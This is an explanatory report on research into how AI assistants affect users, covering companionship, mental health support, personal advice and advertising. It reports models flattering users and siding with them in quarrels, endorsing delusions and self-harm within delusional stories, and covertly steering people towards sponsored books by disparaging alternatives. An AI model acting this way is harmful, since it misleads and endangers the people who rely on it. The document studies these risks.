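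Memory had no measurable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their health. People did notice it. Those with the memory version scored it 84 out of 100 on average for remembering earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the version without. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, compared with 14 for a relationship-seeking manner. People even thought that friendly versions without memory remembered more than reserved ones did. This is some evidence that memory isn't what makes people attached to an assistant. Memory may still matter more for practical tasks, or after a year of shared history.

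These results are for the average member of the public, who talked to the model for a few minutes a day in a closely supervised study. A trial of 2,000 people could easily miss a severe harm that affects one user in ten thousand, but in a product with a billion users, that harm would affect 100,000 people.

### How close are real products to the dose in the trial?

Before the month began, Kirk and colleagues asked their 2,028 participants about their use of AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The paper also reports that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used products designed for companionship, but it does not specify which group these percentages describe. According to a caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same survey, they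 include only people who reported some such use, and respondents could name several products. On that reading, about 22% of all the adults surveyed had used a general-purpose assistant in this way (0.33 × 0.68), and fewer than 2% had used a companion app (0.33 × 0.05).

Even people who say they have an AI companion often use a general-purpose model. In *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), 467 such people each described one companion. Three-quarters of these companions ran on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fifth ran on a dedicated companion app.

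Assistants have also become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like their steered Llama at λ = 0.28, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment. The trend is more informative than the exact value of λ, because the scores come from one model rating single answers to prompts that the team designed to bring out such behaviour. Models released in 2026 may score higher or lower.

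The same steering also made Llama more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer.

### Companion apps and short-term relief

Companion apps, which people use for company more often than they do general assistants, seem somewhat worse for wellbeing, though the evidence is weaker. For *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. People who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it a lot or told it a great deal about themselves. The study compared companionship with other uses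 of Character.AI, such as entertainment, so it doesn't show that using a general assistant is good for people. Users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were also more likely to come for companionship, so their isolation may have come first.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to establish the order of events by surveying 1,182 users of the app and following up with 439 of them after an average of twelve months. In the second survey, people who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the effect that intensive use would have on wellbeing through less time with others, which is very small (−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02). The study can't confirm even the direction of causation, because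 it measured time with others only in the second survey. Someone who had become depressed might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to the app. People who had used the app most intensively at the start were also less likely to answer the second survey.

Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies that have found companions help with loneliness, including short-term experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Results over longer periods have been less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

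These findings can all be true, because a conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are by the end of the month, and the same person can both benefit and become dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified "satisfied dependents", a group of companion users who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. Chatbots built for therapy are a separate case and have their own clinical trials.

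### When the model changes

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT and OpenAI trial, with GPT-5, and some people with AI partners described their grief on Reddit. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. A single update reached both programmers who wanted better code and people who had talked to the model every night for a year, because they were using the same product.

OpenAI had some warning of this reaction. In the November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues, both ordinary and heavy users of voice mode appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a similar, earlier reaction among users of a companion app. In a study by Laestadius and colleagues, Replika users reported intense loss after company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended their relationship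 with the chatbot.

Even a temporary outage can upset people. When Character.AI went down one day in June, posts in its Reddit community rose from about 33 an hour to more than 30 times that rate, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Many posters described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. But the community has about 2.5 million members, so even a thousand posts an hour come from a very small share of them.

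A developer may have good safety reasons to make a model less warm or less flattering. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is somewhat encouraging because people who started with a reserved model liked it more as the weeks passed. But nobody in the trial switched versions partway through, so these people had no friendlier version to miss. The goodbyes suggest that a cold manner can hurt people who are already attached. Of those who said goodbye to the most reserved version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

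In about 4% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the writers credited their AI companion with helping them through a crisis. Abruptly replacing the model could take that support away when a user needs it, even if the new model is safer for most users.

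## How safe is mental health support from a general assistant?

The leading general assistants now handle most simulated crises well, but there is very little trial evidence on how they affect people with a mental illness. The evidence for purpose-built tools is somewhat better, but in the main trials, staff reviewed conversations and were ready to step in. Someone using ChatGPT can't count on that oversight.

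### Trials of purpose-built tools

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness and trained it on conversations based on established psychotherapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Users had unlimited access with daily prompts for four weeks, then could still start conversations for another four weeks but received no prompts.

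Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, Therabot users' symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These figures compare users with their own starting scores, so they probably overstate Therabot's effect. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and some would have improved without the chatbot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users still improved more than the control group, who were on a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist.

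The Dartmouth trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, as Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. A second model checked whether users were in crisis, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent. Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot supervised by clinicians. A review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, calls for larger trials that ideally compare such chatbots with another active treatment.

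Flourish, a wellbeing app, is meant to help people before they become ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly with users about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 486 students at three American institutions and asked a randomly chosen group to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks. The rest went on a waiting list. By the end, users scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on positive feelings than the waiting-list group. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among users. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

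Some of the smaller benefits may be due to chance, because the study had at least eight main outcomes and none of the differences in trend would be statistically significant after the simplest correction for testing that many. Two of the authors work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it, although researchers with no stake in the company collected the data. During the trial, software scanned conversations for signs of risk and showed users crisis services where needed. Trained staff, supervised by a clinical psychologist, reviewed the flagged conversations.

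Flourish ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, so it differed from ChatGPT in its instructions, exercises and human oversight.

### ChatGPT against a therapy app

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind is an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small, practical steps towards a goal. The ChatGPT group had no such structure and were told to talk three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them.

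Depression scores, measured on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Researchers usually consider a change of about 3.3 points the smallest that matters to patients, so both benefits were modest. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or general wellbeing.

The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The trial was therefore too small to show that they work equally well. More than a third of participants never completed the final survey, and everyone knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they rated their mood. Kuta and colleagues also excluded people who were having psychiatric treatment. Their results give some reason to think that ChatGPT can help people with mild symptoms, but they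 don't show how it affects people with a severe illness.

### Unsafe answers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Moore and colleagues tested whether models met basic standards of care. They gave GPT-4o and several Llama models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model 75%. Most models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. But answers to a survey may not predict how a model treats a user with one of these conditions.

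The second experiment is more relevant to safety. The researchers wrote messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and gave the models a detailed prompt drawn from clinical guidance. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model scored below 80%. The models did worst on delusions, to which GPT-4o responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, none of the models said that the user was alive.

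Commercial therapy bots did worse than GPT-4o, and only about half of their replies were appropriate. Noni, a bot on the counselling platform 7 Cups, replied to the same user by acknowledging "difficult feelings after passing away". The researchers sent each bot only ten messages, so the exact scores are uncertain. However, *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) later found that models trained for mental health, such as SoulChat2, were also consistently worse than the general GPT-4o-mini at identifying a crisis, judging its severity and deciding when to escalate it. A product labelled as therapy may still be unsafe if it has neither a good model nor human supervision.

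For the leading general models, the 2025 results on suicidal users are now largely out of date. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. The simulated users faced suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse, several of these at once, or none. Risks could emerge gradually, as they often do in life. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for handling risk, 96 out of 100, and the weakest set-up scored 52. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 99, which also covered qualities such as supportiveness and respect for the user's autonomy.

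Models mostly lost points for not asking enough questions. Their average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, which means finding out how immediate the danger is, what is contributing to it and what protects the person. A weak model might answer a desperate message kindly and suggest a helpline but never ask whether the person is safe tonight, and a reader could easily mistake that for a good reply.

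Vowels and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recognised explicit risk but misjudged its severity. Severity can be difficult for people to judge too. When clinicians rated the K-Bench conversations, any two of them agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 66% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent. A model that disagrees with one clinician about an intermediate case has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

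Telling a model to behave like a therapist did not reliably make it safer. A therapeutic prompt improved the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and worsened it in 37, with almost no change on average. The large gains were among weaker models. Letting models reason for longer didn't help on average either.

K-Bench also has limits. GPT-4o graded the conversations, although it matched the clinicians' consensus on 94% of items. The test cases are private, which stops companies from training on them but also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Each simulated user had only one conversation, whereas real users may write for months. A 20-turn test can't detect the decline after long histories that appeared in the DelusionEval replays. K-Bench also tested the models without the memory, filters and crisis features that a consumer product may add.

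### What therapy involves besides a good answer

Moore and colleagues reviewed ten clinical guidelines and manuals from the United States and Britain to define good therapy. Most include empathy and a trusting relationship, but also much that therapists do outside the conversation, such as setting homework, managing medication, helping with housing or work, and arranging hospital admission when necessary. Moore and colleagues also doubt that a program can form a full therapeutic relationship, since it has no identity and nothing at stake. However, Therabot's users reported a bond similar to the one patients report with human therapists, so people can at least feel such a relationship with a chatbot.

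A therapist also has to challenge a patient, which can conflict with being helpful in the ordinary sense. Suppose a person with OCD asks an assistant whether they might have left the stove on. A reassuring answer is reasonable the first time. By the fortieth time, the reassurance may be part of the illness, because it brings a few minutes of relief and strengthens the urge to ask again. A therapist would notice the pattern and stop reassuring them, but an assistant that treats each question separately might give a reasonable answer every time and still leave the person worse off. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) reports that people described this pattern on Reddit.

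Continuity matters for a similar reason. If a patient sounds hopeless on Tuesday and misses an appointment on Thursday, a therapist can ring them. An assistant with memory may retain Tuesday's conversation, but if the user doesn't return, it usually can't find out why. Vowels and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify who or where a user is, contact the right service or confirm that help arrived.

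Giving assistants more power to intervene would create other problems. A false alarm might send the police to someone who was quoting a song, and people who fear a call to the authorities may stop confiding. Vowels and colleagues therefore want rules in place before any clinical use for who responds to an alert and when a clinician takes over.

It is also unclear who is accountable for bad advice. A licensed therapist owes patients a duty of care and can lose their licence for neglecting it. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that with a general assistant, responsibility is spread among the designers, the provider, regulators and the user, so nobody clearly answers for the advice. The law may close part of this gap, since some US states already restrict therapy by AI alone. Professional bodies have also begun to give guidance, such as the American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory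 on chatbots and wellness apps. Vowels and colleagues cite this advisory, along with recent reviews, for risks that include poor crisis management, excessive reliance and the reinforcement of delusions.

### The case for access

For many people, the realistic alternative to an assistant is no help at all. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which waits for mental health services averaged more than three months. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Some people can't afford treatment or are ashamed to ask for it. A general assistant costs little or nothing, is available all night, and is often already on the person's phone.

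Many users say mental health support from a general assistant helps. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used a model for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful. Nine per cent had received a dismissive, incorrect, offensive or otherwise bad response.

Aghakhani and Rezapour used language models to classify 5,126 Reddit posts from 47 mental health communities. Of these, 1,782 were positive about AI, 1,120 were negative and nearly all the rest were neutral. Among posts comparing AI with therapy, 639 described it as worse, 163 as better and 478 as a useful addition. People who preferred AI typically had trouble getting professional care. People were more positive about using it to organise their lives or work towards recovery than about using it for companionship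 or repeated reassurance. About half the posts mentioned a risk or limitation, most often dependence, followed by worsening symptoms. Aghakhani and Rezapour warn that such posts are not evidence that AI helps or harms people in general.

The argument from access is strongest for people with mild problems, such as someone who wants to put their thoughts in order while waiting for an appointment. The people in the ChatGPT trial were similar, and Vowels and colleagues consider the leading models good enough for careful use in low-risk emotional support. The argument is weaker for people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality, because they may need a human response within hours, and the Therabot trial excluded such people. A good conversation might encourage someone to see a doctor, or relieve them just enough to put it off, and it isn't yet clear which happens more often.

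### The Raine case

The best-known allegation against a general assistant concerns Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, who died by suicide. His family's complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT for homework and that it later became his confidant. The family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also claim that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

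OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most*, the post in which it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It wrote that its priority was to ensure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", and promised to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. The admission about long conversations is relevant to the family's account, but it was general and doesn't establish what caused this death.

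The suit is now part of a larger proceeding, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle 13 cases against OpenAI together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)), though other accounts count 12. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the case for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). It is still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026)).

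### Delusions

Some of the coordinated suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

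Experimental findings make these allegations plausible. Sycophancy is especially risky here because clinical guidance tells therapists not to go along with a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested what happens when a user mentions self-harm as part of a delusional story. In an ordinary conversation, the disclosure prompted a safety response, but within the delusion some models treated it as meaningful and endorsed it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost immune to this, but three smaller open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, failed badly.

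In the same study, instructing models to assess the user's distress did not make them less likely to confirm a delusion. They improved only when the instructions told them to check for delusional thinking and explained how to respond to it. Even then, they intervened less often than in ordinary conversations. A safety system that looks only for sadness or mentions of suicide could miss an elated user who hasn't slept for three days and believes they have been chosen for a mission.

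The experiments show that a model can reinforce a delusion. It is much harder to know whether a model can cause one in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and develop grand ideas, and so might spend whole nights with a chatbot. The illness could lead to the heavy use, the use could worsen the illness, or both.

### What case reports can show

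A chat log shows what the user wrote, what the model answered, and whether it missed a warning or encouraged a dangerous belief. One log can prove that a failure is possible and give a developer something to fix. Logs can't show how often such failures happen, because families and lawyers bring forward the cases that went terribly wrong.

Establishing cause from individual cases is even harder. Suppose that 100 million people use an assistant, and that without it 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. If the assistant had no effect on that risk, 10,000 users would still die, many of them soon after talking to it. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 100 more deaths, which would be very hard to pick out from the other 10,000. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent 100 deaths, but nobody would know whose. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why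 reports of users' deaths could keep accumulating whether the assistant did harm or good overall.

OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress don't show whether the assistant contributed to it, because they measure how often distress appears in conversations, whatever its cause. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who use different assistants, or none, and include people at high risk. An ethical trial would need staff ready to intervene, as Therabot's trial had, so it would test a safer service than the one people use at home.

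## Do people follow an assistant's recommendations, and whom do these serve?

Someone who wants a novel for a long train journey can look at the suggestions on a bookshop's website or ask an assistant. The website usually relies on a conventional recommender, which learns from customers' behaviour. One common method gives each reader u and each book i a short list of numbers, p_u and q_i. It adjusts these until multiplying them together roughly reproduces the ratings or purchases on record. The predicted score for a book the reader hasn't tried is then

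score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Suppose a reader's list is (2, 0.5) and a thriller's is (1.5, 0). Their score is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. A love story with the list (0.5, 2) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the site shows the thriller first. The method needs no information about what happens in either book, but it works badly for new books and new customers because there is no past behaviour to learn from.

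A language model has learned from reviews, reading lists and arguments about books, and it continues the conversation with titles that fit the request. A user can therefore ask for something no purchase record captures, such as a book for a grieving father who hates sentimentality. The model tends to favour famous books because people write much more about them. It can also produce plausible titles for books that don't exist. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had compiled with AI, and ten of its fifteen books were not real.

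The usual remedy for invented titles is to make the model search a catalogue. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built such a system for an experiment on sponsored books. They turned the title, author, genre and description of each of 5,495 e-books into a vector, did the same with each request, and ranked the books by how close their vectors were in direction to the request's. The model received the top five and chose how to present them.

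A catalogue search makes it much more likely that a recommended book exists, but it doesn't remove the bias towards popular books. In this case, the catalogue came from two Goodreads lists of the decade's best books, so obscure titles had little chance of appearing. Models can also still make false claims about real books, as they occasionally did when Salvi and colleagues told them to promote certain titles.

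Memory can improve the suggestions further, for example by letting the assistant take into account that the user once complained about a slow novel. But assistants often get no feedback on whether the user finished the book, whereas a shop has a record of what its customers buy next.

### Do people act on personal advice?

Bad advice about a job or a marriage can do lasting damage, and people seem quite willing to follow an assistant's advice on these subjects. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, which recruited 2,302 people as a representative sample of the UK. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

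Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal subject reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing the model to give more actionable or more cautious advice made no clear difference.

People were only slightly more careful when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice, and the rate didn't fall significantly when the advice was more consequential or harder to reverse. But the participants were a sample of the general public, and most of their problems were fairly minor.

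Advice on personal subjects did not make people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal subject had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group (a difference of 0.09 on a combined score), but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something.

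The 75.6% figure probably overstates GPT-4o's influence. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative. Others may already have been planning to do what the model suggested, such as going to bed earlier. The trial didn't compare GPT-4o's advice with advice from a friend or a professional, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a person.

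It also provides little evidence about unsafe advice, because a second model checked every message and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

An assistant's advice can be good by ordinary standards. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared answers to 50 requests for help with self-discipline without knowing which came from a model. They preferred answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-rated replies on Reddit, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But they judged the advice only by reading it, and the trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests that people can like advice and follow it without feeling better a few weeks later.

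### Does personalisation make advice more persuasive?

A product with memory could become more persuasive as it learns more about its user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh each day.

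On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with a profile. Willingness then rose in every group. It rose fastest in the profile group, which had closed about half of its initial gap by the fifth day.

The wording of the instructions on tailoring answers may have caused the drop, since both personalised versions had these instructions and the control version didn't. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off, but that can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first session.

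The result is also consistent with the small increase that Luettgau and colleagues found, because they asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked them the same day what they were willing to do. Together, the trials suggest that personalisation has a modest effect over a few days or weeks, and that talking to the chatbot repeatedly may matter more. Neither trial tested an assistant that had accumulated a year of someone's conversations.

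After five days in the DeepMind trial, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People in the profile group remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before, although only the difference for experts was statistically clear. The declines fit the ChatGPT trial in which a month of personal conversations made people less inclined to discuss their problems with a human. Everyone in the DeepMind trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how people's attitudes would have changed without one.

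### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks about a quarrel usually gives the assistant only their own side, and a sycophantic model may then approve of whatever they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

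Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how this affects users. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of messages with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. People who got the supportive model felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right than those who got the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict. They then felt 43% to 62% more strongly that they were in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

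Changing a reply's tone or disclosing its source didn't protect people from its influence. In one experiment, warm and machine-like replies had similar effects on people's judgement. In another, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral model, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The critical model can also be wrong, since it is given only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many people later failed to apologise.

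The "dependence" in the title is also milder than emotional reliance. It means that people trusted the supportive model more and were about 13% more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. Developers want users to return, so they still have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery. The other person in the quarrel, who has no say in this, may not get an apology as a result.

### How advertising works in ChatGPT

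Advertising lets someone outside the conversation pay to influence what the user does next. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They were short texts with a link, in a section labelled "sponsored" below the chat. In October OpenAI announced ads with pictures, initially for people generating images in the United States. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans see no ads, and OpenAI maintains that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

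OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is still less than a dollar for each of OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users, so the company has a strong incentive to earn more from each conversation.

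A separate system chooses the ads. It turns the conversation into search queries and vectors, much as the book catalogue did, and looks for ads that match, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. The system considers several turns of conversation and holds an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Advertisers can't see the queries that led to their ads, as Southern reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026). This gives users some privacy, but it also keeps advertisers from knowing whether their ad appeared beside a shopping question or something personal the user had confessed.

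When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company accepted some ads for health and financial products, and had changed its rules four times since March. A company can accept ads for health products without showing ads to someone who is describing an illness, but it isn't obvious whether a complaint about bad sleep would count as a sensitive health conversation.

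Besides selling advertising, a company can earn money from recommendations by charging a fee on sales. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants for completed purchases, though it said this did not give their products preference in the results. OpenAI's newer Dots agents can make purchases themselves. A fee on sales gives a company a reason to want the user to buy something, even if it doesn't favour any particular product.

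Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when it promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that many conversations are too personal for ads, and that an assistant with advertisers has a second motive when a user mentions a problem such as poor sleep. It said that even ads outside the answer would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend in the product. These are reasonable concerns, but Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. OpenAI's main argument is that ads help pay for a free version. The free version benefits people who can't afford a subscription, although they are also the ones who see the ads.

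### What happens when the sponsor is inside the answer?

ChatGPT's ads are separate from its answers. An experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how much more powerful advertising could become if they were not. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". People who noticed some bias then tried to name the promoted books. The last column gives the average share of correct guesses, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

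| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored one | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

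About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Putting these books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with search. Labels and an explicit warning reduced the rate by less than 6 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported any bias.

The models often persuaded people by making the other books look worse. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats about the others or described them briefly and flatly. Labelling the sponsored book does not correct this.

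It is less clear whether people would have paid for these books. At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After learning which books had been sponsored, about 5% of each persuasion group switched from the book to the money. So people seem to have valued the books they were steered towards about as much as others valued theirs. But keeping the book meant giving up only a dollar, and choosing the wrong novel is a small mistake, so the results may not apply to choosing a loan or a course of treatment.

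Earlier work also found that people miss labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers asked participants about a "sponsored" icon in a chatbot's answers, and about half of those asked had not noticed it. Users also seem to dislike the idea of such ads. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% found ads in a model's answers unacceptable, and many worried about hidden influence.

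*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products and found that one short request from the user removed this bias in all of them. The remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. It also helps only people who think to use it, and most participants in the book experiment saw no reason to be suspicious.

### Insomnia on Monday, a mattress on Friday

Suppose someone on ChatGPT's free plan writes on Monday that they haven't slept properly for weeks. On Friday they open a new conversation and ask for a good mattress under £500.

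If memory is on, the assistant can use Monday's conversation when it answers on Friday. This could save the user money. For instance, if they had written that they lie awake worrying about work, the assistant could tell them that a new mattress is unlikely to fix that. But the same information would help a seller, because it shows that the buyer is exhausted and may pay a lot for relief. Whether using it is acceptable depends on whom the answer is meant to benefit.

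The ads should follow a stricter rule, because ChatGPT picks them from the topic of the current conversation and not from past chats or memories (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*), though this may not hold in every country. Under that rule, the user would see mattress ads on Friday because they had asked about mattresses.

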